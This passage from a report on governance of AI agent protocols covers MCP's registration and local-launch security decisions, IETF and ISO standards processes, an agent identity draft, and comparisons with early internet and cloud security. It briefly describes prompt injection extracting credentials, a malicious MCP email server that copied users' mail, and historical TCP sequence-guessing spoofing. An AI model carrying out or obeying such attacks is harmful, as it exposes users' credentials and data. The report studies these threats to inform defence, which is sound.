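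The difference in arguments about process is harder to interpret. Wang and Zhang attribute it to the extra coordination that corporate governance requires, but the projects were also doing different work. A2A's pages include discussions of software kits, examples and documentation, whereas most of the ERC-8004 records come from one forum thread about a proposal. A2A's participants may have discussed process more partly because their project was further along. Process took up 53% of the ERC-8004 discussion in its final two months, although that figure is based on only 17 records.

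Trust and security made up only 4% of A2A's discussion, but that was roughly 160 records, about three times as many as in ERC-8004's much smaller discussion. The share was small because so much of A2A's discussion was about building and documenting software, so it doesn't show that contributors neglected the subject.

Wang and Zhang repeated the labelling with three other language models and added 33 more Ethereum proposals, bringing the Ethereum total to 1,664 records. The share of process arguments was still about twice as high in A2A as in Ethereum, and participation was still very unequal in both. One result reversed in the larger sample, where almost all the Ethereum contributors belonged to one connected network and A2A's public discussion looked more fragmented than before. The researchers suspect that A2A's important conversations happen in committee calls and private meetings. If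 so, a study of public comments would miss much of companies' influence, as would a study of NIST's docket.

### How agents register with servers

Two decisions about MCP show how its maintainers have divided security work between the protocol and the people who use it. The first concerned how an agent identifies itself to a server. Under OAuth, which MCP uses, a developer normally registers an application with a service in advance, so the service can find out who is requesting access. Advance registration does not suit MCP, because an agent may need to use a server that its developer has never heard of.

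MCP's March 2025 version relied on Dynamic Client Registration, which lets an application register itself when it connects. Authorisation was optional, but developers who used it had to implement the registration step correctly, and many lacked the expertise. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of real servers accessed over the internet, in which 96.6% of the tested servers had a flaw connected with this kind of registration. Some of the flaws could let an attacker intercept the codes that grant access.

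That figure covers only MCP servers that had tried to add authorisation. It still reflects badly on the protocol, because nearly all of those developers made mistakes. Training might help if only a few had, but an error this common probably means the design is too hard to implement correctly.

In November 2025, the maintainers changed the preferred way for an application to identify itself. It now gives the server a web address for a document that describes it. Bucknall and colleagues link this change to the flaws reported in the study. The maintainers also knew about the underlying problem from their own work, because Carleton had explained at a conference that October how attackers could trick users into granting access.

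Replacing the method took about eight months, which supports the argument that a small group can act quickly. Removing the old method is taking longer, because the maintainers kept it as a fallback so that existing servers would continue to work. They marked it as deprecated, or due for removal, only in July 2026. The project's new policy gives developers twelve months to move away from a deprecated feature, so the weak method will probably remain available until at least July 2027, more than two years after it entered the specification.

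### Who must guard local launches

The other decision concerned servers that run on the user's own computer. An application starts such a server by reading a command from its configuration file and passing it to the operating system. In April 2026 OX Security reported that MCP's official kits did this without checking the command, so someone who could influence the configuration might be able to run harmful software. Every product built on the kits inherited this behaviour.

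One proposed remedy was to require a manifest, a published description of each server, and to let applications launch only verified servers. Although Anthropic had given MCP away four months earlier, it was the one that replied, saying that MCP did not have a vulnerability. The protocol relies on the configuration being trustworthy, so each application's developer has to protect it. The project then updated its security policy to make this position clear.

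Anthropic's position is reasonable for a program that one person installs and configures, because anyone who can secretly edit files on that person's computer can probably do damage without MCP. The position is less convincing for a product that accepts settings from other people, especially if its developer assumed that the official kit would check them. A large software company has a security team to notice the gap, but a five-person firm may have chosen the kit so that it would not have to study such details.

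Bucknall and colleagues note that the remedy would have stopped every existing local server from launching in the usual way until its author had published a manifest and applications had added the checks. With registration, by contrast, the maintainers could add a safer method and leave the old one running. A manifest requirement would protect people only if applications refused to launch servers without one, so the maintainers had to choose between breaking existing products and leaving the protection to each developer.

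They chose the option that kept everything working. As a result, each application developer must build their own safeguard, and users are left unprotected if the developer does not. Other parts of MCP follow the same pattern. The specification tells users to understand and consent to everything a server does with their data, and when the official registry opened, its operators postponed scanning servers' code until a later version.

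Bucknall and colleagues suggest a less disruptive approach, in which the official kits would warn users by default when an agent connects to an unverified server. The maintainers could also use the deprecation policy they adopted in July. They could introduce manifests as an option, persuade the developers of the largest applications to favor servers that have them, and then give the remaining server authors twelve months before the kits stop accepting unchecked commands.

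## Who takes part in the standards bodies

MCP's core maintainers can approve a change at a fortnightly meeting, whereas standards bodies take longer and let more people take part. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is open to anyone, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives each participating country one vote. Writing a standard at either body takes months of skilled work, and the people who can spare the time are usually paid by an employer to do it. The IETF's main text on agent identity has six authors, each from a different company.

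### How a proposal moves through the IETF

A proposal starts as an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit and that expires after six months unless its authors renew it. It advances only if a working group adopts it. The group revises the text by email and at meetings until its chairs judge that there is "rough consensus". A steering group then gives final approval, and the text joins the RFC series, in which the IETF publishes its standards.

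Bucknall and colleagues describe how, under rough consensus, participants hum to show support and the chairs decide whether the group agrees and whether it has dealt with the objections. Because the chairs don't count votes, one good objection can outweigh ten people who like the draft, and a company gains less by sending extra staff than it would in a ballot. The process also gives the chairs a lot of discretion.

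Adoption is the hardest step for a draft. *The Web We Weave*, by Khare, Karan and colleagues, found that working groups adopt about 20% of drafts and that about 75% of those become RFCs. Out of 100 drafts, about 80 are never adopted and about five are adopted but don't become RFCs.

Each year the IETF forms a nominating committee by drawing ten people at random from volunteers who have taken part recently, for example by attending three of the last five meetings. The committee appoints the steering group and other leaders. Most of these leaders serve two-year terms, whereas MCP's lead maintainers hold their positions for life. Twenty qualified participants can also petition for a recall committee, again drawn at random, which can remove an IETF leader by a three-fourths majority.

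The lottery makes it hard for a company to put its own people in charge, but it has little direct effect on any one draft. The leaders chosen through it appoint the working group chairs, and the chairs and authors do most of the work on a draft.

### How concentrated influence is

Khare and colleagues studied 2.1 million emails from 2000 to 2019. They linked two people whenever one replied to the other, then ranked each person by how often he or she lay on the shortest path between other participants. The top 10% sent nearly 44% of the emails. Between 2010 and 2019 they also wrote 32% to 42% of the drafts, depending on the year.

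This is partly circular, since a person who writes many drafts will get many replies. The researchers therefore also tested whether an author's earlier position in the network predicted whether a working group would adopt a new draft. The best measures of position predicted adoption modestly, scoring about 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect prediction.

Of the 915 most influential authors in 2015–2019, 342 worked for just ten organisations, and about 253 of those worked for the network equipment makers Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson or Juniper. Bucknall and colleagues report complaints that companies have captured the IETF by paying employees to take part "as individuals", and that its combative working style puts off non-profit groups.

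The IETF became less dependent on a few individuals. In 2000–2004, removing the most influential 5% of participants would have cut the largest connected network by more than half, while in 2015–2019 it would have taken removing 15%. But *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023) found that people with official roles were sending a growing share of the messages. Working group chairs also rose from 6% to 10% of active participants, which may explain part of that growth.

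### Who wrote the agent identity draft

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the main IETF text on agents. Authentication means proving who you are, and authorisation means establishing what you may do. The first version, in March 2026, had authors from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler and Ping Identity. An OpenAI employee joined for the second version, and an Okta employee had joined by July. Ping Identity and Okta both sell identity management.

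The authors took the draft to WIMSE, a working group that deals with how running programs prove their identity to each other. Pieter Kasselman, the first author, co-chairs the group with Justin Richer. At the July meeting in Vienna, another author presented the draft, and Richer handled the question of whether to adopt it.

The IETF notes record four people in favour, including Nick Steele of OpenAI, a co-author. One person objected that the draft muddled its definitions, and another asked whether agents should be treated separately from other programs. Richer said a formal call for adoption would follow because there seemed to be support. The draft was an individual submission when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April, but WIMSE had adopted it by 9 September.

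Kasselman's two roles are not improper, and the notes record when Kasselman spoke with "chair hat off". Still, a chair knows better than most people what a working group will accept. Khare and colleagues found that 87.5% of new chairs had been among the most influential 20% of participants the year before.

WIMSE had other drafts to consider. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, by Ni and Liu (2026) of Huawei, was already in its third version in February. In Vienna, a participant said that a similar draft had come up several meetings earlier. An earlier start did not lead to adoption. The later draft had a broader scope and a wider group of companies behind it, and the notes don't show which mattered more.

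Other companies have also written drafts. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several extensions of OAuth. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts Kasselman's framework for platforms that run many agents for each customer. Paul Carleton works for Anthropic and is a core maintainer of MCP, so Kasselman's framework had a prominent user within weeks of the Vienna meeting.

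| Draft | Authors' employers | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues | AWS, Defakto Security, Okta, OpenAI, Ping Identity, Zscaler (one each) | Adopted by WIMSE by September 2026 |
| Ni and Liu | Huawei (two) | Individual draft, February 2026 |
| Xue | Alibaba Group | Individual draft, July 2026 |
| Carleton | Anthropic (one) | Individual draft, August 2026 |

### How a user's authority reaches a service

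Kasselman and colleagues explain how to combine existing protocols, mainly OAuth and WIMSE's own work, rather than propose a new one. The combination lets a service identify both the agent making a request and the person the agent is acting for.

Suppose a finance manager wants the invoice agent to schedule payments. The agent first receives a unique identifier and short-lived credentials. The software around the model holds these credentials and must never expose them to the model, so a prompt injection cannot trick the model into giving them away.

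1. The agent sends the manager's browser to an authorisation server, a program that issues permissions.
2. The manager signs in, preferably with a passkey, and approves the access the agent has asked for.
3. The server sends the agent a code.
4. The agent returns the code and proves its own identity with its own credentials. Someone who had stolen only the code could not do this.
5. The server gives the agent an access token.
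6. The agent sends the token to the payment service with its request, and the service checks the token before it acts.

The token contains several fields, each of which lets the service check something different:

| Field | In this example | What the service checks |
|---|---|---|
| `client_id` | The invoice agent | Is this agent allowed here? |
| `sub` | The finance manager | May this person schedule payments? |
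| `aud` | The payment service | Is the token meant for this service? |
| `scope` | Scheduling payments | Does the request fall within the permission? |
| `exp` | Ten minutes from now | Is the token still valid? |

The service must consider both the agent's identity and the manager's, so that a company can block the agent without locking out the manager. Many organisations still use fixed API keys for their agents, which the paper calls an "antipattern", a common but bad solution.

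If the payment service consists of several smaller programs, it can exchange the access token for a transaction token tied to one payment, and pass that between them instead. A thief who finds the token for a $500 payment in a log file cannot use it to send $50,000.

For a riskier request, the authorisation server can send the manager a phone notification asking for approval. Clicking "yes" in the agent's own window is not enough, because the server has to make the final decision. The authors concede that the protocol they suggest for this works poorly when approval is needed halfway through a task. Otsuka and colleagues criticise the OpenID Foundation's proposals for relying on the same protocol, which they think cannot keep up with the number of actions agents take.

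The draft leaves out how an instruction such as "pay this month's suppliers" becomes a list of permissions. If the agent requests broader permissions than it needs and the manager approves them, every later check will succeed, as with the $1 million contract.

The draft also lets an agent identify its software with a web address, now the preferred method in MCP. As an alternative, it still allows Dynamic Client Registration, which MCP's maintainers marked for removal the same month.

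### A disputed plan for agent communication

Identity is only part of the IETF's work on agents. In May 2026, Suresh Krishnan of Cisco asked for a session on whether to start a working group for agent communication. His request, *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026), was approved on 11 June, and the session took place in Vienna on 23 July.

Three of the eight presenters came from Huawei, two from Cisco, and one each from Nokia, China Mobile and Alibaba. Most of these companies build or run networks. The presenters wanted a new layer between protocols such as MCP and A2A and the connections that carry their messages. This layer would keep track of a long task involving several parties so that, for example, a traveller could tell an agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight.

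The chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions. These are five of the results, from the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), which are still a draft:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Should it form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
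| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Most people wanted a working group but thought the plan for it was wrong. Some may have wanted a wider scope, not a narrower one, since one presenter pointed out that "correct" does not mean "complete". The last two rows are more worrying for the proposal, because a protocol has no effect unless someone builds it, and over three times as many people offered to work on the documents as to build anything from them.

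One participant asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their systems on a new IETF layer when both already handled long tasks at scale. Another noted that MCP's next version would drop protocol-level sessions. Ted Hardie suggested describing the work as passing context between parties, partly so that those communities would not see it as an attempt to replace their protocols. Others wanted to shrink the plan or drop its overall framework. Someone from MCP had already proposed a change to the charter.

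The proposed charter excluded "AI agent behavioral security". Altanai Bisht objected, arguing that the protocol should at least carry signals that help applications detect misuse such as fake calls. If the exclusion stays, this group will leave the framing of agent conduct to others. The chairs moved the dispute over scope to a mailing list.

The IETF has also split off several narrower subjects. One working group, Web Bot Authentication, is standardising how automated visitors prove to websites who operates them. The IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) proposed another group on how programs find agents and learn how to contact them. The proposed group would submit a protocol for approval in December 2027, a much slower pace than MCP's.

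Agent identity came up again at the November meeting in San Francisco. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Heather Flanagan, a digital identity consultant, mentions discussions in the OAuth and WIMSE groups and a new session on tracing delegation. She thought much of the discussion was about old problems that the internet standards community had never fully solved.

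### Work at W3C, the OpenID Foundation and OWASP

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's standards, has so far done much of its agent work in community groups. Anyone can join these groups for free, but what they publish is not an official W3C standard. One group is working on a protocol for agents. In April, W3C (2026) announced another group, on how to check an agent's identity, controller and authority before dealing with it. The same month, a third W3C group watched a demonstration of an identity standard for MCP and banned bots from its mailing list.

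In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less direct overlap between the two organisations than one might expect with so many groups involved. People also carry ideas from one group to another. In November 2025, for example, members of W3C's agent protocol group discussed having A2A use the OpenID Foundation's system for establishing trust between organisations.

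The OpenID Foundation works on agents through a community group on AI identity management, which published a paper on the main problems in October 2025. According to the foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026), its subgroup on threats wrote the foundation's comment to NIST. The subgroup's chair is a product director at the security company Semperis. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OWASP's list of ten agent risks has too little detail for a company to derive specific controls from it.

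### How countries vote on a standard

At ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission, a national standards body or a committee usually proposes new work, and the participating countries vote on whether to start it. Experts nominated by those countries then write a draft. National bodies comment on the draft and eventually vote on it. It passes only if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.

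A small country's vote counts as much as that of the United States. If 40 countries vote and none abstains, 11 can block a standard that the other 29 support. But the vote comes after the experts have chosen the structure and most of the wording, so a country that could not pay anyone to attend the drafting meetings can do little except object. A large company, by contrast, can have employees on several national delegations at once.

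The joint committee on AI, SC 42, had not produced a standard specifically about agents when Bucknall and colleagues reviewed its work in 2026, but much of its general AI work applies to agents. The ITU has begun its own agent standards. Its members are governments, but companies can pay to join the standards work and submit text.

In Europe, a committee called JTC 21 is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. It belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two federations of national standards bodies, and larger countries have more votes. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 committee members, of whom 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society.

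That corporate share is lower than in the Technology Policy Institute's list of comments to NIST, where it is nearly three-quarters, although one figure counts people and the other counts organisations. Neither figure shows who wrote what. National bodies cast the votes in JTC 21, so a company with four employees on the committee does not have four votes. Those employees may still have more influence than a vote would give them if they draft the sections that everyone else only comments on.

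The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) lets companies join directly. In 2025 it published baseline security requirements for AI that built on a code of practice from the British government. This suggests that a government can shape a standard without a majority of the seats if it brings a finished text.

China has its own national committees, including TC260, which covers cybersecurity. Bucknall and colleagues report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has started work on agent standards. Chinese companies also supplied five of the eight presenters at the IETF session on agent communication, though two of the five worked for Huawei in Canada. None of the six companies behind the adopted identity draft is Chinese.

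### Whether outsiders have changed any text

Clear cases of a public-interest group changing the wording of an agent standard are hard to find. European rules help consumer groups, trade unions and environmental organisations take part in standards work, but do not give them a vote. At the IETF, these groups can take part like anyone else if they can pay for someone's time.

An outside concern may be raised at a session without changing the charter. In Vienna, one participant mentioned that the American Bar Association was interested in how a framework might record who owns an agent, so that lawyers could establish liability. Another asked who would remain responsible after an agent's credentials had expired. The minutes record both points but no resulting change to the charter.

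The IETF publishes each version of its drafts and the emails about them, so readers can trace changes. If its group on agent communication eventually covers behavioural security or lasting ownership, the public record should show who asked for it. ISO and CEN-CENELEC usually keep working drafts and comments within their committees, so a consumer group that changed a sentence there would find it hard to prove.

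Singapore, a small country with one vote at ISO, wrote its own guidance instead. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, the same month that NIST published its questions. The framework has four parts: limiting an agent's risks before deployment, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. It therefore combines the infrastructure and operations framings. Otsuka and colleagues also list an earlier document from the country's Cyber Security Agency, which names identity spoofing as a threat to agents and sets out authentication controls.

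A government agency can publish such a framework without winning a vote or persuading rival companies to agree on a text. The framework lists a company's responsibilities, but it does not give two companies' agents a common way to prove their identities to each other. A company in Singapore still depends on protocols such as OAuth and MCP for that, and on the people who write them.

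## Comparison with early internet security

The internet's core protocols also came from a small group of people, researchers working for the US Defense Department who designed them in the 1970s for a network whose users largely trusted each other. Engineers have spent four decades adding the missing security. Some of their fixes now protect most people online, while others have hardly spread. A fix generally did well when an organisation could benefit from adopting it alone, and badly when the benefit depended on others adopting it too. Whether an organisation can benefit alone is also a useful test for agent protocols.

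### A network of trusted users

The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, opened ARPANET in 1969 so that research computers in different places could share resources. According to Bucknall and colleagues, an informal group of graduate students wrote its first protocol. The students assumed a single, uniform network, so the protocol could not handle the radio and satellite networks that ARPA built next. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn directed work on a replacement, which became TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each computer an address and routes packets of data between networks. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) makes sure the packets arrive complete and in order.

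Clark (1988) ranked the designers' seven goals in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*. The first was to keep communication going when parts of the network failed, and the last was to account for the resources people used. In comments added in 2013, Clark observed that the word "security" is not on the list, and that the paper doesn't even hint that someone might cause a failure on purpose. Clark put security first when drawing up requirements for a future internet in about 2008.

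Most early users were academics, and home access seemed implausible. Bucknall and colleagues quote the view that a community of scholars should not need "walls as high as the sky", and that people that skilled could climb them anyway. However, Steven Bellovin, a security researcher at AT&T, notes in *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*, a reprint of a 1989 paper with later comments, that the military's Defense Data Network encrypted the links between its switches even for unclassified traffic. Such encryption protects against outsiders tapping the line, but not against dishonest users of the connected computers.

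### How an attacker could fake an address

Every packet carries a source address and a destination address, much like an envelope. According to *Attack Class*, a guide to source-address spoofing, the network usually examines only the destination. A sender can therefore spoof the source address by writing in someone else's, or one that does not exist, and the packet will still arrive.

The reply goes to the real owner of the address, so the attacker never sees it. TCP should have made that a serious obstacle, because opening a connection takes three messages:

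1. The caller asks to connect.
2. The server sends a starting number to the caller's supposed address.
3. The caller sends the number back, and the server accepts the connection.

An attacker who could guess the number did not need to see it. Morris (1985), in *A Weakness in the 4.2BSD Unix TCP/IP Software*, showed that the number could be guessed in the version of Unix from the University of California, Berkeley, which raised it by 128 every second and by 64 for every new connection. Suppose an attacker connects from its real address and receives the number 1,000,000, then connects again one second later under a forged address. If nobody else has connected, the server's number will now be 1,000,192, so the attacker can send that back without having seen it. The computer that owns the forged address would normally break off the connection, so the attacker also has to overload it or wait until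 it is switched off.

Guessing the number helped attackers because Berkeley's remote-login tools accepted commands from any computer on a trusted list, without a password. If the accounts computer trusted the payroll computer, an attacker only had to pose as the payroll computer. Bellovin later stressed that this kind of login was Berkeley's own practice and that no official standard had endorsed it. TCP's designers had never promised that the numbers would be hard to guess. But many organisations ran Berkeley's software and so adopted the assumptions built into it, as developers now do with MCP's official kits.

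In November 1988 Morris, by then a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. The Morris worm disabled more than 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. It ended the idea that users could rely on each other's good behaviour, but it is weak evidence against TCP/IP itself, because it exploited mistakes in particular programs. Five months later, Bellovin's *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* provided stronger evidence by describing flaws that would remain even if every programmer implemented the protocols correctly.

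Few people acted on the warnings. Bellovin recalls that guessing attacks got little attention until the hacker Kevin Mitnick used one against the researcher Tsutomu Shimomura. A newspaper reported on the threat on the morning of 23 January 1995. In *I would suggest*, a post to a security mailing list that day, Metzger (1995) directed people who had read the report to Bellovin's paper. Morris had described the attack almost ten years earlier.

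The repair was comparatively easy to introduce because a server could start choosing unpredictable numbers without changes to any other computer. Bellovin published a method in 1996, but it spread less widely than he had hoped, partly because operators of very large web servers did not want extra work at the start of each connection. Many systems used random steps instead, and some of these were also fairly predictable. By 2004 Bellovin thought that buggy code caused most of the internet's security problems, so better protocols would have prevented only some of them.

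### How TCP/IP beat the official standard

Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival to TCP/IP, had much better official backing. It began in 1977, when the British computer industry proposed a set of network standards at ISO. By the mid-1980s IBM, Digital Equipment Corporation, the European Economic Community and many national governments supported it.

The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, was one of OSI's American supporters. The bureau and the Defense Department preferred different protocols, so in 1983 they asked the National Research Council to settle the matter. The *Executive Summary of the NRC Report on Transport Protocols* (1985) recommended that the department adopt OSI's transport protocol alongside TCP and eventually use only OSI's. A majority of the council's committee wanted to commit to OSI at once, although no large operational system yet used its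 protocol and ARPANET had run entirely on TCP for two years. A minority preferred to wait for a demonstration. The committee expected commercial OSI products to save the department 30% to 80%.

The committee also found no significant difference in security between the two protocols. If it was right, engineers would have had much the same security flaws to fix had OSI won.

In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compliant products from August 1990. Bradner, a member of the IETF's steering group, noted in his column *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (1994) that the use of other protocols, especially TCP/IP, continued to grow. Tech Monitor reported observers' view that agencies had left most of the OSI technology they bought in its wrapping. A federal panel concluded that no single family of protocols met all of the government's needs and advised agencies to consider what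 they already used and what the market offered (Federal Register, 1994). The government dropped the requirement in May 1995 (NIST, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2*, 1995).

In IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, the historian Andrew Russell attributes the project's failure largely to its openness. Any interested party could take part, including companies that wanted to slow the work down. Computer engineers and telephone engineers could not agree on a basic design, so they put both designs into the standard, which made it larger and more complicated. Companies then had to buy the specifications from ISO on paper. TCP/IP's designers had a simpler task. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes a message from Andrew Sullivan summarising Russell's argument that they had only one customer to satisfy, the Defense Department.

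The Department of Defense also paid universities and a contractor to write TCP/IP for Unix and for IBM's operating systems, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Department of Defense*. In 1987 Barton Burstein, a marketing manager at a network equipment company, compared OSI with TCP/IP and said, "At the OSI side there's no product." Noel Chiappa (2013), in an email to a mailing list on internet history, thought Russell had put too much weight on the standards process and too little on TCP/IP's head start in users. The two explanations are compatible, since TCP/IP had more time to grow the longer OSI's committees argued.

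The US government supported both TCP/IP and OSI, so the outcome was not a victory of the market over government. It funded working code for TCP/IP, and its order to switch to TCP/IP in 1983 succeeded because ARPA controlled the network and the software existed. Its purchasing rule for OSI failed because agencies had few useful products to buy. Anthropic used a method similar to ARPA's when it released MCP with free development kits and finished servers.

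US policy has since changed. A 1995 law directs agencies to use standards from voluntary industry bodies, and the government notes in its list of *Federal Information Processing Standards Publications* that it no longer needs to mandate its own versions. NIST's preference for industry-led agent standards follows that policy. The OSI experience is a more direct warning for the proposed IETF group on agent communication, which received far more offers to work on drafts than to implement the protocols.

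### Why encrypting the web took so long

HTTP, the protocol that delivers web pages, originally had no encryption. Anyone on the path between a reader and a website, such as the operator of a café's wireless network, could read or change a page. HTTPS prevents this by sending the same messages through an encrypted connection. The browser first checks the site's certificate, a file in which an organisation the browser trusts vouches for the site's identity. These certificates use the X.509 format, one of the few parts of OSI still in wide use.

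Netscape, which made an early browser, developed the encryption behind HTTPS in the 1990s. The IETF published its own version in 1999 and the HTTPS specification in 2000. Yet Bucknall and colleagues cite a finding that in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default, and most smaller sites did not support HTTPS at all.

The technology had worked throughout those 17 years, but certificates cost money and even experts found them hard to install. Site owners also had little incentive to use HTTPS. They had to pay for it and set it up, while visitors got most of the protection, and owners who did nothing lost very little. The main exception was payment pages, where the card industry required encryption.

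Three changes made HTTPS common:

- Let's Encrypt, a certificate service, made certificates free and automated much of the work.
- Browsers began to warn visitors about unencrypted sites, so owners who did nothing now risked scaring people away.
- The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

Bucknall and colleagues do not estimate how much each change contributed. The federal rule covered only government sites, and its deadline had passed before the 2017 measurement, so it cannot have been enough alone. The browser warnings probably had the widest reach, because a few companies could change what almost every visitor saw. The warnings would have been much less fair to small sites if certificates had still been expensive.

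HTTPS was an easier fix than most because browsers already supported it, so a single website could adopt it without waiting for other sites.

### Repairs that depended on others

Three other upgrades have taken longer. The adoption figures come from Bucknall and colleagues' review of public statistics and research:

| Upgrade | What it adds | Adoption in 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | Many more internet addresses | About 50% of users | Poor compatibility with the old version, IPv4 |
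| RPKI | Signed records of which network may announce which addresses | About 50% coverage, reached only recently | Coordination among organisations |
| DNSSEC | Signatures on answers from the internet's address directory | Below 10% | Little benefit until others adopt it |

DNSSEC protects the domain name system, which turns a name such as a bank's web address into a computer's numerical address. An attacker who forges that numerical address can send a customer to the wrong computer. The IETF published the current design in 2005. It works only if the bank signs its records and the customer's internet provider checks the signatures, so neither gains much by going first. HTTPS has probably also reduced demand for DNSSEC, because a false site usually cannot show a valid certificate for the bank's name.

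Routing has a similar problem. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can deliver to, and for a long time they had no good way to check whether an announcement was true. With RPKI, a bank can publish a signed record naming the network that may announce its addresses. The record helps only if other networks reject announcements that conflict with it.

Bucknall and colleagues include IPv6 among their examples of slow security adoption, but its main purpose was to provide more addresses. Its slow adoption better shows how hard it is to replace a protocol that works well enough. IPv6 became a standard in 1998 and carried only about 1% of internet traffic in 2013, according to IEEE Spectrum. Early adopters still had to run the old version to reach everyone else, so IPv6 was an extra expense for many years.

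In 1992 some of the internet's technical leaders favoured replacing the old version with a protocol from OSI, and the wider community revolted. Russell attributes the revolt to prejudice against OSI. Crocker (2013), who was then on the IETF's steering group, disputes that account and blames the leaders for choosing before the community had finished its evaluation. In both accounts, the community was able to overrule its leaders. MCP's community cannot do that under its present rules.

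### How far the comparison applies to agents

MCP benefits from the same network effects as TCP/IP, and its designers also left much of the security to other software. Bellovin (2004) wrote in *TCP/IP Security Retrospective* that TCP was not meant to be secure, that people should add security above or below it, and that too many application designers had ignored this. Anthropic similarly expects each application's developer to protect the commands that start local MCP servers. This can work if developers know what they are responsible for securing, but Berkeley's login tools show how easily they can miss it.

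Companies funded the main agent protocols, whereas a government agency, ARPA, funded the early internet. Companies can lose customers if their agents are unsafe, a risk ARPA's researchers did not face, but they also have a stronger reason to release a product before a competitor does. Commercial funding does not guarantee early attention to security, since the first version of MCP to include authorisation made it optional.

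Agent protocols have spread much faster too. Bucknall and colleagues note that the internet took about two decades to connect as many computers as MCP had servers after 15 months. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because an MCP server is a small program that one developer can write and publish, while computers on the early internet were expensive. Even so, MCP's maintainers have had far less time to find mistakes before large numbers of people depended on the protocol.

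Security researchers began studying MCP's weaknesses early, and NIST asked about agent security 14 months after MCP's release. This is an improvement on Clark's list of goals, which omitted security, but finding a weakness early does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. Morris described the guessing attack only two years after ARPANET switched to TCP/IP, when changing the software would have been fairly easy.

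The biggest difference is in the AI models themselves. An encrypted message can still contain a prompt injection, just as a phishing page can use HTTPS. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that behaved properly for 15 versions before its publisher secretly added code to copy users' emails to an outside server. A signature would have confirmed that the new version came from the same publisher, but not that the publisher was honest. To catch the change, someone would have had to inspect the code or notice where the emails were going.

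People remain about as vulnerable to scams over time, but developers update AI models every few months. An update can introduce a weakness that nobody has tested for, but it can also make a model harder to fool for all of its users at once, without the coordination that DNSSEC requires. Bucknall and colleagues are probably too pessimistic in treating the internet's difficulties as a lower bound on what agent protocols could face. MCP's maintainers changed their preferred registration method within a year, and a safer default in an official development kit can reach many products through an ordinary software update, although removing the old option takes longer.

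### Which early choices matter most

The internet's history suggests that standards writers should start with protections that require both sides of a connection to cooperate. For agents, these include a shared way to show who delegated a task and a signature that the receiving service can check. If an invoice agent hands a payment to a sub-agent, the bank can verify the whole chain of authority only if every program in the chain records its step in a form the bank can read. Adding these protections later would be much like deploying DNSSEC, which has been slow partly because domain owners must sign their records and resolvers must check the signatures.

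A company can add other protections at any time without asking anyone else to change. It can run an agent in a sandbox, shorten the life of the agent's credentials or require approval for large payments. These measures may be just as important for safety, but delaying them by two years would do less lasting damage, because each company that adopts them benefits immediately.

The HTTPS remedies are a reasonable model for protections in between. Bucknall and colleagues suggest free tools that scan and certify MCP servers, and purchasing rules under which large companies and government agencies accept only verified servers for critical work. They add that such incentives cannot work until the protocol defines the protection, and many important protections are still undefined. HTTPS already had a finished specification when browsers began to push sites to adopt it. A government that required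 verified agent servers before anyone had agreed what "verified" meant would be closer to repeating its OSI mandate.

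## Comparison with cloud security

Cloud computing means renting computers or software over the internet. In some ways it is a closer precedent for agents than TCP/IP, because companies sold it commercially from the start and its standards had to divide security work between provider and customer. Usually the provider is responsible for the underlying systems and the customer for its own accounts and settings. This division has lasted about fifteen years, but a 2023 break-in at Microsoft's email service exposed a gap. Customers had to watch for intruders in their own mailboxes, and most of the victims lacked the records to do so.

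### How the first cloud standards formed

Two NIST employees, Mell and Grance, wrote the definition of cloud computing that most people still use. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Special Publication 800-145, 2011), a seven-page document, describes the cloud as on-demand access over a network to a shared pool of resources, such as servers and storage, that a customer can obtain and release quickly. It sorts services into three models: rented machines, platforms for running a customer's own programs, and finished software.

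NIST had settled most of its definition of cloud computing by 2009, two years before it formally asked for public comments. In a note in the fifteenth draft of *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, Mell and Grance (2009) expected "a spirited debate by the public and private sectors". According to NIST, its staff had already shown earlier drafts to government and industry, and people used the fifteenth as the working definition long before it was official. That draft was also the American contribution to work on an international definition. NIST received many comments after its request in January 2011 but made only a modest number of changes, so anyone who wanted different categories needed to reach NIST in 2009.

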